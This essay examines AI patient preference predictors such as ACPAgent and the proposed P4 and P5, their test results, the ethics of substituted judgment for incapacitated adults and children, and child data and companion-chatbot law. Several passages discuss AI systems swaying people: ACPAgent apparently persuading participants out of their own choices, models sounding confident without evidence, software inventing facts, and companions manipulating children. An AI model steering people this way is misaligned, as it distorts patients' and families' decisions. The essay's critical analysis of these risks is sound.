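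In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) built a prototype called ACPAgent on GPT-4o and tested it with 15 adults in Singapore, aged 41 to 68. Each participant chose the daily activities and goals of care that mattered most to them and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life.

The participants then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing over what to do. For each scenario, they first recorded whether they would want resuscitation, then read ACPAgent's recommendation and its reasons, and said whether they agreed. The prototype used these responses when making its next recommendation.

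Participants agreed with ACPAgent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). But in nine of those cases it had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, so it matched their original choice in only 56 (about 75%).

The participants may have found the tool's reasons persuasive, or they may have been reluctant to contradict a confident explanation. Sim and colleagues took the nine cases as a sign that influence ran in both directions. That could be useful to someone still working out what they want. But counting these cases as accurate predictions treats changing someone's mind as if it were predicting their choice. An incapacitated patient cannot object to a persuasive wrong answer, and her family may find it as convincing as the participants did.

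Always predicting the more common answer in each scenario would have matched the participants' original choices in 53 cases, only three fewer than ACPAgent. This comparison is a little unfair to ACPAgent, because nobody knew the more common answers beforehand. Even so, the result gives little evidence that ACPAgent learned what was distinctive about each person.

In 13 of the 19 mismatches, ACPAgent recommended resuscitating someone who had refused it. In the other six, it recommended withholding resuscitation from someone who wanted it, an error it made in almost a fifth of the 32 cases where participants had asked for resuscitation. ACPAgent gave a yes-or-no answer rather than a probability, so a doctor could not have set a stricter threshold for withholding treatment.

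The workshops were more informative about what people might want from such a system. Participants imagined four roles for it:

- a conversational aid that helps people work out their values
- an educational tool that lets them rehearse difficult decisions
- a legal proxy that defends their earlier wishes when relatives disagree or they cannot speak
- a proxy whose decisions a human must approve

Errors matter less in the first two roles, because the person can correct them. The other two may appeal most to people with nobody to rely on. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

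P4-DT has the highest reported accuracy of any P4-style system, at 81.7% in an August 2026 test with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. With so few patients, one or two unusual people could change the result considerably. If each patient answered the same number of questions, each would account for more than eight percentage points. The 81.7% also shouldn't be compared with the 68% for surrogates in other studies, because accuracy varies with the scenarios used. Surrogates scored ten points higher in the easier scenarios that Shalowitz and colleagues used. A fair comparison needs the same patients and questions, along with the score for always giving the most common answer.

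GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones might infer more from the same information. Their predictions would still need to be tested on a larger sample and compared with the base rate.

### Why nobody can check the answer that matters

These tests all used answers from real people who could say what they wanted, or from simulated patients whose choices the researchers already knew. A predictor is meant for someone who can no longer answer, and even if she recovers, her illness may have changed her views. If she had left a clear record of her wishes, nobody would need the prediction.

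Applying a test result to a patient therefore requires three assumptions. The people in the test must be enough like the patient, but someone in her fifties at a workshop may think about resuscitation differently from a woman of 85 with heart failure. What they say about an imagined illness must be close to what they would choose in a real one. And the patient's wishes must not have changed since she produced the data. Ahmad called a failure of the last assumption the "frozen self" error. A patient who once wanted every treatment may come to prefer comfort as her illness progresses, while a model trained on her old emails still predicts that she wants every treatment.

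Earp and colleagues suggested a partial test of these assumptions. Researchers could ask people who are likely to lose capacity soon what they want, and see whether a tool using only earlier data predicts their answers. If participants later recover, researchers could ask them again. This test would be much closer to the real situation than a workshop, but it would still leave out people who lose capacity without warning, such as the young woman in a vegetative state, and those who never recover.

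People's own inconsistency also limits how accurate any predictor can appear. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes language models built from more than 500 survey answers per person. The models predicted 71.7% of further answers correctly, about 88% of people's own score when they answered the same questions again. People therefore matched their earlier answers only about 82% of the time. In another study, models based on interviews and surveys reached 86% of people's own consistency, so their actual accuracy was much lower than 86%.

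The same problem arises with medical treatment, which these studies did not cover. If a patient would have given one answer on Monday and another on Thursday, there may be no single correct prediction, and the model should then give a probability near 50%. Earp and colleagues warned in 2024 that language models can sound equally confident whether or not they have good evidence, and said developers must address this before anyone uses P4 with patients.

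The lack of a perfect test is not a reason to reject predictors while accepting relatives, since nobody can check a relative's answer either. Earp and colleagues reasonably proposed comparing every method against the same hypothetical choices. This can show which method better predicts what people say they would want, but not how often any method would be right about patients who cannot speak. A hospital therefore should not tell a family that a tool is "80% accurate" about their mother.

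### No known use in hospitals

In October 2025, *Patient preference predictors revisited*, by Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, reported that no clinical setting had adopted a preference predictor, 18 years after the first was proposed. Ahmad likewise wrote that nobody had yet deployed AI surrogates in clinical practice. Work in 2026 was still at the prototype stage. The National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, describes an early prototype that the NUS Medicine team is extending as a proof of concept. The page cites the 86.7% agreement from the ACPAgent workshops, but the 75% match with people's original choices better indicates how well a system predicts.

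Ferrario and colleagues blamed the delay on design, arguing that developers have treated predictors as substitutes for advance directives, which give a few general answers whatever the setting. A family in a neurological intensive care unit has to keep making decisions as the patient's condition changes, and one prediction about resuscitation does not help much. This is a good criticism, but it probably doesn't explain the whole delay. Starke and colleagues described their 2025 model as the first proof of concept, so for most of those 18 years hospitals had no tested tool to adopt.

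Surrogates seem open to using a preference predictor. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but they thought surrogates should decide how to use the prediction. Some feared that hospitals would use the predictor to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased against minorities. The first fear has a clear basis, since a hospital could save money by withholding treatment at a higher value of *p* than patients would accept. If hospitals do adopt predictors, they should have to publish the threshold they use.

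The most promising proposal avoids much of the validation problem by making the prediction while the patient can still correct it. According to Earp and colleagues' 2026 review, Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested that P4 could draft an advance directive while the patient still has capacity. Her corrections would show where the model had misunderstood her, and the finished document would record her own decision. She might still accept a persuasive draft too readily, as some of the ACPAgent participants may have done. Asking for her own answers before showing her the draft would reduce that risk.

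The woman in the care home can no longer do this, and current predictors would not help her daughter much with the camera. The main tests have covered resuscitation and other medical treatment, not being watched in one's own room. A language model could still search her mother's old letters and emails for remarks about privacy. The daughter could then read them in context and decide what they show.

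## Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Suppose the woman in the care home catches pneumonia and will probably die without a ventilator. She left no instructions about this, and her daughter doesn't know what she would have wanted. Suppose also that the hospital has a predictor that is nearly always right, though nobody has yet built one, and it gives a 95% chance that she would have refused the ventilator. If the daughter follows the prediction, her mother will very probably get what she would have chosen. But even a more accurate prediction could not settle whether following it respects her mother's autonomy.

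### The argument from former autonomy

Wilkinson and colleagues divide substituted judgment into a factual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (the surrogate ought to decide the same way). The argument for predictors uses both:

1. The patient once ran her own life, and her surrogate should still respect her for that.
2. Respecting her former autonomy requires choosing what she would have chosen.
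3. An accurate predictor identifies that choice better than her surrogate can.
4. Therefore her surrogate should follow the predictor, or at least consult it.

It is easier to show that the daughter should consult the tool than that she should follow it. She has a reason to consult it if she might learn something new from it. But she may know something the tool doesn't take into account, such as a remark her mother made at a friend's deathbed, so her own judgment after seeing the prediction could be better than the prediction alone.

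P4's supporters do not fully accept the second premise. In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) described choosing what the patient would have chosen as one way, but not the only way, to respect her former autonomy. In their 2026 review, Earp and colleagues agreed with a critic, Schwan, that a predictor should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's values, even if she would have chosen another. If a man would refuse an intravenous drug only because needles terrify him, his surrogate should not refuse it for him.

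It is sensible to want predictions to reflect a patient's values rather than passing fears, but this makes predictors harder to test. Researchers compare predictions with the choices people say they would make, so a tool could score perfectly and still predict a refusal that comes only from a fear of needles. Someone would have to judge which choices reflect a patient's values, and a doctor who disliked a prediction could dismiss it as the result of a passing fear.

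### Statistics about other people

Critics of P3 argued that even an accurate prediction fails to respect a patient if it is based on the answers of people like her. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people at a concert climbed the fence without paying. Each person there is 90% likely to have cheated, but few of us think a court should fine a woman in the crowd on that figure alone, because it isn't based on anything she did. Similarly, we learn nothing about how the patient thought from the fact that most women of 85 would refuse a ventilator.

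But a court that lacks evidence can let the woman go, whereas the daughter cannot avoid deciding, because withholding the ventilator is as much a decision as using it. If she ignores the statistics, she may end up relying on her own preferences. Personal evidence also depends on generalisations. Doctors who know that a patient was a Jehovah's Witness can infer something about the patient's views on blood transfusions only because most Witnesses refuse them.

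The objection still has some force when a prediction relies on a characteristic that could not have been the patient's reason. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse blood because of her faith, but a postcode is not a reason to refuse a ventilator. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* notes that an accurate predictor may need data of the second kind. A correct prediction may also reflect injustice if the patient's preference comes from the mistrust of medicine described earlier.

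P4 is meant to answer the objection by using the patient's own words. Starke and Jox thought this was not enough, because respecting a patient also requires understanding the reasoning behind her preferences. Earp and colleagues replied that it helps a family to know that a grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma, even if they don't know why. That is true, but as with Margo's directive, his reasons can determine whether the preference still applies. If he wanted only to spare his wife years of caring for him, and she has since died, he might no longer refuse.

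### A prediction is not a decision

Even if a bank correctly predicts that a customer would give £100 to a charity, it may not send the money until she tells it to. Funer and Hempeler make a similar point about treatment, using a distinction from Buchanan and Brock. An advance directive is evidence of what a patient wants, and by signing it she also authorises others to treat her accordingly, but a predictor can supply only the evidence.

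Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, went further and denied that a P4 prediction can meaningfully respect the autonomy of someone who has lost capacity. Earp and colleagues reconstruct one of his arguments as follows. If acting on presumed preferences respects autonomy, then a doctor could respect the autonomy of a patient who still has capacity by secretly giving her a placebo, on the reasonable assumption that she would prefer it. But that would be deception, which plainly does not respect her autonomy.

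Earp and colleagues replied that what respect requires depends on the circumstances. A capable patient's current choice takes priority, and deceiving her undermines that choice. When she can no longer choose, a decision based on her values respects her more than one based only on other people's view of her interests. This answers the placebo case, in which the doctor deceives a patient he could have asked.

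Their other examples are less convincing. Doctors do renew prescriptions, store tissue for future research and treat unconscious patients in emergencies without specific consent each time. But patients who get repeat prescriptions or donate tissue have given at least general consent. The unconscious patient hasn't, though the benefit to her may be enough to justify treating her.

Annoni seems right that following a prediction is not the same as obeying the patient, though Earp and colleagues seem right that it would be worse to ignore her values. The difference between following a prediction and obeying the patient matters most when the predicted choice looks unwise. If the woman had signed a valid refusal of ventilation, doctors should normally respect it even if they thought it foolish. If a tool only predicts that she would refuse, her daughter can weigh that against other evidence of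 her wishes and, where the law allows, against her chance of a good recovery.

Annoni thought other goods could justify predictors, such as honouring the patient's identity and easing the burden on surrogates. Neither requires the patient's authorisation. A nurse who plays a patient's favourite hymns honours that patient's identity, even if the patient never asked for them. The burden on surrogates can be severe. *Surrogate Perspectives* cites research in which a third of relatives with a decision-making role in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions.

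### Preferences the patient has not formed

The third premise holds only if there is a choice for the tool to identify. Many people make up their minds about a treatment only when they face it, after questioning the doctor and talking to their family. If the woman would have accepted the ventilator from one doctor and refused it from another, there may be no single answer to what she would have chosen. Her daughter would then have to decide based on her mother's best interests.

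People can also have a clear preference that rests on a mistake. Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, pointed out that we are bad at predicting how we will feel in future health states and how well we will adapt. For example, someone may often write online that she would rather die than live with a serious spinal injury. A system that correctly predicted this preference would reproduce her mistake, since many people with such injuries find that life is better than they expected.

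Earp and colleagues replied that directives have the same problem, and that human surrogates also rely on fixed memories. A predictor might have more recent information than a daughter who has not seen her mother for months. This is a good reply to anyone who trusts directives but rejects predictors because people's preferences are unreliable, but it doesn't show that surrogates should follow a correct prediction of a mistaken preference. If a newly paralysed patient with capacity asked to die, good doctors would, before stopping treatment, make sure she knew how other people live with such injuries. If she lacked capacity, her surrogate should likewise ask what she would want if she knew this, which her old posts may not show.

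### What families may lose and what patients want

Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues also feared that families and doctors would treat the prediction as the final answer. A family facing a painful choice may find it hard to go against a number. Doctors may feel legally bound by it, because courts have put substituted judgment above best interests and an accurate predictor would look like the ideal form of substituted judgment.

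They imagined a patient, Ms P., who is on a ventilator with failing kidneys. Her children don't think dialysis will help her, but the tool predicts that she would want it. This adds to their distress, because they have to work out how her three-year-old Facebook posts relate to her present condition, knowing that she liked to seem happy to her friends.

Earp and colleagues would let families decline P4 unless the patient was known to want it, and would keep humans responsible for the decision. They note that relatives who disagree with doctors already have to give reasons. A conflicting prediction might help a surrogate notice that grief or money worries are influencing the decision. It could also support a son who has always deferred to his father and now has to decide for him.

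Making the prediction tool optional may protect families less than it seems to. If one sister wants to see the prediction and the other doesn't, someone must choose between them, and relatives who refuse to look may seem to have something to hide. Hospitals could reduce undue deference to the prediction by asking relatives for their own view and their reasons before showing it to them.

Most people seem to support using a predictor. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people who imagined losing capacity in a car accident. 78.9% supported using a predictor and 15.2% opposed it. The survey predates P4, so it doesn't show that people would let a model read their emails. If a hospital used a predictor for everyone, it would go against the wishes of about one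 patient in seven.

The surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives* wanted control over predictors because they bear the responsibility for the decision. Patients in earlier research wanted their families involved and spared distress, but most cared more about having their own preferences predicted accurately. A surrogate has power for the patient's sake, so the patient's wishes about the method should normally prevail.

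A correct prediction could help the patient but still distress her relatives if it contradicted them. Some of the surrogates were sure they knew what the patient wanted, and such confidence is associated with less distress, even though it may be misplaced.

Doctors may be harder to persuade. In a German survey that Earp and colleagues discuss, anaesthetists and internists were hesitant about such tools, mainly because they could not see how the AI reached its conclusions and feared it would overlook a patient's individuality. Bravo and Bernier analysed 65 publications in *Ethical Issues in the Potential Use of Predictors of Patient Preferences* and supported developing predictors, as long as they assist human decision-makers rather than replace them.

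### Marchegiani's dilemma

P4 is supposed to respect patients better than P3 because it draws on their own words. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that it does not. If a patient's digital records contain relevant evidence, meaning beliefs, values or commitments she has expressed that bear on the decision, P4 is unnecessary because her family and doctors can examine that evidence directly. Without such evidence, P4 is unhelpful because it can only fall back on patterns that its base model learned from other people. It may then mislead her family, because its answer still seems personal.

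Marchegiani illustrated this with Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. In one version, Alice had messaged a close friend at length a month earlier about a right-to-die case, and said she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But her family would also learn from the messages when she said this, to whom and how seriously, and P4 loses all of that in training.

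In another version, Alice's records contain nothing relevant, but P4 still predicts that she wants to stay on life support. Marchegiani thought a third version, in which the evidence conflicts, was the most realistic. For years Alice repeated her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin. Recently she told a friend that she had doubts, but she hid them from her family. A fine-tuned model tends to reproduce the views that appear most often in its training text, so P4 would probably reproduce the belief she was starting to question.

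A family cannot read decades of emails, so Marchegiani proposes a search tool called the Patient Preference Retriever. It would find passages related in meaning to a medical question and show them word for word, with dates, context and links to the originals. It would list passages for and against treatment separately, and the family and doctors would judge them. It could also find decisions the patient had already made, such as concluding in a conversation that she wanted to donate her organs.

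The retriever would be easier to check than P4, but it would not be neutral. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might not have wanted life-sustaining treatment. But someone can want every chance of survival and still want to donate her organs after death. The sample also lists a remark about the importance of her faith as a sign that she might have wanted treatment. Sorting the passages involves interpreting them, so it might be better to present them unsorted.

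The retriever is also worse for privacy. A search for a patient's views on life support could reveal her affair to her husband, or a friend's secrets to her children. Marchegiani suggested that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

Earp and colleagues published their review a month before Marchegiani's paper, so it is not a direct reply to hers. They did suggest that P4 could give reasons, such as a dated email, for the family to assess. Marchegiani objects that nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular text, so the email it cites may not be what produced the prediction. A system that first retrieved passages and then reasoned from them would be easier to check, but much of its value would come from the retrieval.

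A better answer starts from their claim that P4 would infer the patient's underlying preferences and apply them to new situations. Relevant evidence may be scattered across thousands of messages about pain, money, risk and dependence on others. No single message would settle the question, or even turn up in a search, but together they might support a good prediction. A family reading the messages could miss the pattern, which weakens the claim that P4 is unnecessary when relevant evidence exists.

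Marchegiani could reply that the pattern is only a statistical inference. But relatives make similar inferences when they say "she would have hated this", and we don't usually think they are ignoring her values. The right test of whether P4 makes such inferences well would compare its predictions with those of relatives who had read the retriever's results. Until P4 does better in such a test, the retriever is the safer choice because families can check what it shows them.

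### Three more modest uses

One proposal is that P4 could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct. Funer and Hempeler also describe a simpler algorithm that would tell a person what proportion of similar people would want resuscitation if their chance of leaving hospital alive were above 30%. The person could agree, disagree or realise that they had never thought about it. Other software could simulate future illnesses or point out contradictions in a draft directive.

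It is less clear how much care would improve if more people had directives. Funer and Hempeler cite a study in which only about one in three US adults had completed a directive. Earp and colleagues cite a summary of research that found no evidence that advance care planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Directives can be vague, out of date or missing when doctors need them. Developers should therefore measure whether patients get the care they asked for, not just how many documents the software produces.

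Preference predictors could also inform best-interests decisions. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that they could make these decisions quicker, more accurate and more consistent, even if it is wrong to base substituted judgments on impersonal information. It notes that best-interests decisions are common in intensive care. This use avoids much of the dispute about autonomy, because the surrogate treats the prediction as evidence of what would be good for the patient and does not claim to be carrying out her choice.

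People's choices are imperfect evidence of what is good for them. If healthy people underestimate how well they would adapt to paralysis, a predictor trained on their answers would make life with paralysis look worse than it is. That error is especially serious when the surrogate's aim is the patient's welfare, so developers should then also use reports from people who live with the condition.

AI could also help patients express a choice so that fewer of them need a surrogate. Funer and Hempeler report that about a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity when key decisions arise. A language model could simplify medical information for some of them, and designers have already made planning websites and visual aids for people with dementia. Such help would be a form of supported decision-making, which in Utah can make a surrogate unnecessary.

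Where it works, this is the best of the three uses, because the patient makes the decision when it arises and can still ask questions. It cannot help someone who is unconscious. The software could also steer a patient by oversimplifying the options or inventing facts. Staff could check for this by explaining the choice again in different words, without the software, and seeing whether her answer changes.

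### If the patient agreed to the tool beforehand

Suppose that before her illness, the woman in the care home had signed a document asking doctors to run a predictor on her letters and emails, and telling her daughter to follow the prediction unless the daughter had good evidence that it was wrong. *Surrogate Perspectives* suggests that directives could record this kind of choice about how others should decide for the patient.

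Her agreement to the tool's use would largely answer the objection that she had authorised nothing. She would have chosen how others should decide about the ventilator, as people do when they appoint an agent, even though she would not have refused it herself. If she understood that the tool might use statistics about other people, the objection to using them would also be much weaker. She could reasonably prefer an accurate method to her daughter's guess, and she would have chosen any reduction in her daughter's role herself.

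But a patient's agreement to the tool would not give her preferences she had never formed, or correct a mistaken belief about life with a disability. Her family might still treat a 60% chance as a certainty. Friends whose messages are in her inbox would not have agreed to the tool.

Marchegiani's objection would also still apply if the woman's records contained no relevant evidence. If she agreed to the tool because she thought it would use her own words, she did not agree to a prediction based on other people's. The tool should therefore show its evidence, and give no answer when it has too little.

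Her earlier agreement also would not settle what to do if her present behaviour conflicted with the prediction. If the tool predicted refusal but she clung to the oxygen mask, her daughter would face the same conflict between past and present wishes that arises with advance directives.

A patient who has the capacity to agree to the use of a predictor can probably also answer questions about treatment. Doctors should ask her those questions first and use the predictor only for situations her answers do not cover.

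## Children and the adults they will become

A system that predicts what an adult patient would choose relies on values she formed before she lost capacity, but a nine-year-old who talks to an AI companion every night has hardly begun to form his. His parents decide for him now, and the adult he becomes will live with the results.

### Where parents' authority comes from and where it stops

An adult chooses her own agent, and a court examines a guardian before appointing one. Most parents get their power by having a child, so it needs a different justification. The usual one is that children need someone to look after them closely for years. In *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003), the philosopher Peter Vallentyne held that people may have rights over a child only if this is in the child's best interest, and concluded that parents have significantly fewer rights than most people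 think.

Taken literally, the condition might let a hospital give a newborn to any couple who would do slightly better than the parents. Hardly anyone accepts that, so parents probably have some claim of their own to raise their child. Parents also have other people to consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration". That wording leaves room for other considerations, such as a sister's needs or the family's rent.

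The paediatrician Douglas Diekema argued in 2004 that the state should overrule parents only when their decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm. On this view, parents should still aim for the child's best interests, but the state could overrule them for refusing insulin for a diabetic child and not for serving too many frozen pizzas. English courts do not use this harm threshold. In 2017 the parents of Charlie Gard, a baby with a rare genetic disease, wanted to take him abroad for experimental treatment, and the Court of Appeal held that the judge needed to ask only what was best for him.

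The harm threshold suits everyday life better, because no family could defend every choice as the best available. Under it, the boy's parents may choose an AI companion for him even if a football club would be better.

### When the child's own view decides

In the 1980s Victoria Gillick, an English mother, challenged government guidance that let doctors, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. The House of Lords ruled against Gillick in 1985 by three votes to two. The majority's reasoning was roughly this:

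1. Parents have power over a child for the child's benefit, because the child needs protection.
2. The child needs less protection as their understanding grows.
3. Therefore the parents' power over a medical decision ends when the child understands that decision well enough to make it.

This "Gillick competence" does not begin at a fixed age and, like an adult's capacity, depends on the decision. Some US states have similar rules for "mature minors".

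English courts later held that they could override a competent minor's refusal of treatment, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that courts have done so when young people who appeared to have capacity refused blood transfusions. A 15-year-old may therefore be able to accept blood but not refuse it. It is odd to hold that she understands transfusions well enough to accept one but not to refuse one, though refusing could call for more understanding because she may die. However, some courts have overruled young people without denying their capacity, which suggests that they give a minor's autonomy less weight than an adult's.

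Wilkinson and colleagues point out that even when a child lacks capacity, a treatment may not be worth giving if staff would have to restrain or sedate the child repeatedly.

### Rights held in trust

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that parents also owe something to the adult their child will become. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) describes Feinberg's distinction between two kinds of children's rights. Dependency rights are claims to food, shelter and care. Rights-in-trust are adult freedoms, such as choosing a religion or an occupation, that a child cannot use yet. Feinberg's argument runs:

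1. The child will have these freedoms as an adult.
2. Other people can violate them in advance, by leaving the adult nothing to choose. Someone who cuts off a baby's legs violates the child's future right to walk.
3. Therefore whoever has power over the child must hold these rights as a trustee would, and protect them from the parents and sometimes from the child.

The bioethicist Dena Davis developed the idea further. In *The child's right to an open future*, Darby (2013) asked whether it applies to circumcising healthy boys.

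The obvious objection is that every upbringing closes some options. A girl who spends her childhood at the piano will never be an Olympic gymnast, but if she tries every activity for only a month, she won't become a pianist either. Nobody can count the futures each childhood leaves open, so parents cannot have a duty to maximise them. Feinberg answered that even small children have temperaments and talents, and that parents should keep open the futures that suit those traits. This helps when a child plainly loves music, but parents also influence what their children come to love.

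In *No right to an open future*, Millum concluded that children have no distinctive right to an open future. Where claims made in its name are justified, the child's interests or other, uncontroversial rights can support them. For example, cutting off a baby's legs is wrong whether or not such a right exists.

Millum seems right that the argument cannot settle how many options parents should provide. The idea of a trust is still useful for the narrower purpose of identifying decisions that the child could not undo as an adult and that did not have to be made in childhood. Keeping a permanent record of a child's private conversations is such a decision, but giving the child piano lessons is not.

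### Predicting what the future adult will want

If parents act partly for the adult their child will become, it would help to know what that adult will want. Wilkinson and colleagues consider P5, a paediatric version of P4 that would estimate this. Nobody has built it. P5 would combine survey data with the child's own words, and an adolescent, unlike an unconscious adult, could also answer its questions directly.

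Their main case is Hannah, who is 12. She had leukaemia at four, and the chemotherapy damaged her heart. Doctors recommend a transplant, without which she will probably die within months. Hannah understands this, wants to go home with palliative care, and says she will not change her mind. The case is based on Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal made the news in 2008. Jones later accepted a transplant, and at 18 said, "I'm glad I changed my mind at the time I did".

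Suppose a P5 had predicted that. How much it should have counted depends on which of three groups Hannah belonged to:

1. **Children who have capacity now.** Adults may refuse treatment even if they are certain to regret it. If mature minors have the same "right to be wrong", a prediction cannot justify overruling them, though doctors could show it to them. Someone who gives adolescents' autonomy less weight could use it to support treatment.
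2. **Children who lack full capacity but will gain it.** Wilkinson and colleagues think P5 is most promising here, especially for adolescents. Very young children have too few settled values for it to work from.
3. **Children who will never have capacity**, because of a cognitive impairment or an illness that will kill them first. No later adult could confirm the prediction, and data from other children may not apply. Wilkinson and colleagues would keep P5 out of these decisions and rely on best interests, including the child's present wishes.

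Wilkinson and colleagues reject the reading of P5 as substituted judgment in reverse, with the future adult deciding for the child. A woman with dementia once had her own values and a stake in what would happen to her later, so she plausibly had a right to decide. But the adult Hannah doesn't exist yet, and she never will if Hannah's refusal of the transplant stands. Doctors who overruled the girl on the adult's authority would be relying on someone who would exist only because they had overruled the girl.

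Predicting what a child will choose as an adult is different from letting the adult choose. Many countries make teenagers wait until 18 for a tattoo so that the adult can decide. This could be seen as a precedent for deferring to an accurate P5, which would spare them the wait, but waiting lets the 18-year-old make the choice. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that predicted preferences can at most be evidence of what is best for the child.

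That weakens the usual case for predictors. P4 might be worth using if it were right 80% of the time, because human surrogates attempt the same prediction and do worse. Parents and doctors deciding in Hannah's best interests are not trying to predict her adult wishes, so an 80% score does not show that using P5 would lead to better decisions than theirs. The adult could also be wrong; for example, someone brought up to distrust vaccines may be glad never to have had any.

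A deeper problem is that a decision can create the child's later preference for it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that parents either accept or decline cochlear implants for their deaf child, and that in each case 90% of the children grow up glad of the choice. A perfect P5 would then predict probable approval either way, so it could not help the parents choose. Wilkinson and colleagues call such preferences self-reinforcing. Others are self-negating. When every option is bad, people may wish they had taken a different one, whichever they took.

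Hannah's case is hard to interpret. Being free to refuse the transplant may have allowed her to reconsider, and she might have resented it for life if doctors had forced it on her. The evidence is also one-sided, because a girl who refuses treatment and dies can't say as an adult whether she was right.

P5 would be more informative if approval differed sharply between the options, say 90% after one and 40% after the other. Even then, researchers would have to rule out that different kinds of families had chosen each option, and wait for the children to grow up. Someone would also have to decide whether to count the child's views at 18 or at 50, which no prediction can settle.

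### The boy and his companion

Companion chatbots raise the same problem. A boy who confides in one throughout childhood may grow up grateful for it partly because it shaped what he expects from a friend, so his gratitude would be weak evidence that his parents chose well.

When the child's parents accepted the terms of service, they agreed that he could use the product and that a company could collect what he says. They could not agree on his behalf that he would be fond of it, and they probably had no idea how it would respond when he was lonely or wanted to stop using it.

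The boy can decide some things alone, such as whether to talk tonight and what to talk about. He cannot agree to the whole arrangement under the Gillick test, because he would have to understand that the company keeps his secrets and may profit from his attachment. A 15-year-old might understand that. She may also need help that her parents should not be able to block, such as advice about violence at home.

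Parents are well placed to make decisions whose effects they can see and reverse. If using an AI product for an hour a night makes their son tired, they can cut it to twenty minutes. They should not be able to let the product manipulate him, let the company keep a profile of him into adulthood, or give up his right to compensation if the product harms him. These terms benefit the company, and parents, as trustees, may not give away what belongs to their child.

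Parents should be able to switch on a companion's memory for their child. Some will argue that they know their son better than any legislator does. If he is autistic, for example, he may find it exhausting to explain himself again every evening, and a companion that remembers him could be a real help. But giving him that help doesn't require the company to keep the record after he grows up.

### Parental consent to a child's data

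Article 8 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies when an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent to process personal data. A child of 16 or older can consent alone. For a younger child, someone with parental responsibility must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check this. Member states may lower the age, but not below 13. Companies that rely on another legal ground, such as their legitimate interests, do not need consent under Article 8.

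The GDPR also comes close to Feinberg's trust. It lets people demand that an online service erase data it collected from them as children, even if a parent consented to the collection. But as with the voice actor's recordings, traces of the data may remain in a model the company has already trained.

The US COPPA rule requires certain online services to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended it in 2025, and the general compliance deadline is April 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025). Services now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC says in its commentary that disclosing data to train AI is not integral, according to Akin's *New COPPA Obligations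 for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025). The amended rule also covers voiceprints and bans keeping children's data indefinitely.

The boy's parents could therefore let him use the companion but refuse to let the company pass his conversations to an AI developer. The protection is weaker if the company trains its own model, because the statement is about disclosure to others.

COPPA bars companies from making a child's participation in an activity conditional on disclosing more personal information than is reasonably necessary, and the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) confirms that this holds even if a parent consents. Maximising engagement is the use of children's data most likely to affect a lonely nine-year-old, but the FTC dropped a proposal to require separate consent for it, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule* reports.

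None of this helps if children can get round the age check. In August, TikTok settled charges that it let children under 13 bypass a restricted "Kids Mode", according to MediaPost's *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M* (2026). In September, a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have vacated an earlier consent decree against the company, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

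### What parents understand

There is little direct evidence about whether parents understand what they approve when a child starts using a chatbot, and research on older products is discouraging. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join an invented social network, and nearly all of them missed a clause under which they would give up their first-born child as payment. Parents might read more carefully when the terms apply to their own child. But in a 2011 survey of US parents by danah boyd and colleagues, many knew that their under-age child was on Facebook, and often they had helped the child lie to join.

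Comments to the FTC suggest the same thing, though they come from interested parties and include no measurements. A games industry association said parents were confused about why they had to consent to each publisher after consenting on the platform. Another commenter thought corporate takeovers made it almost impossible for parents to know who receives which data.

Better evidence may come from California, where a new law requires chatbot companies to test by 2028 whether samples of parents and children can find and use the safety features. Parents can find a feature without understanding what it does, so the companies should also ask them to explain what they have agreed to.

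### Chatbot laws that limit what parents can allow

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and ten of those laws gave minors extra protection, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). California and New York then went further. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said parents "can't compete" with technology companies' engineering and algorithms (quoted in Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

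The two states divide power between parents and the law differently, as the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) show:

| For users under 18 | California, mainly from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
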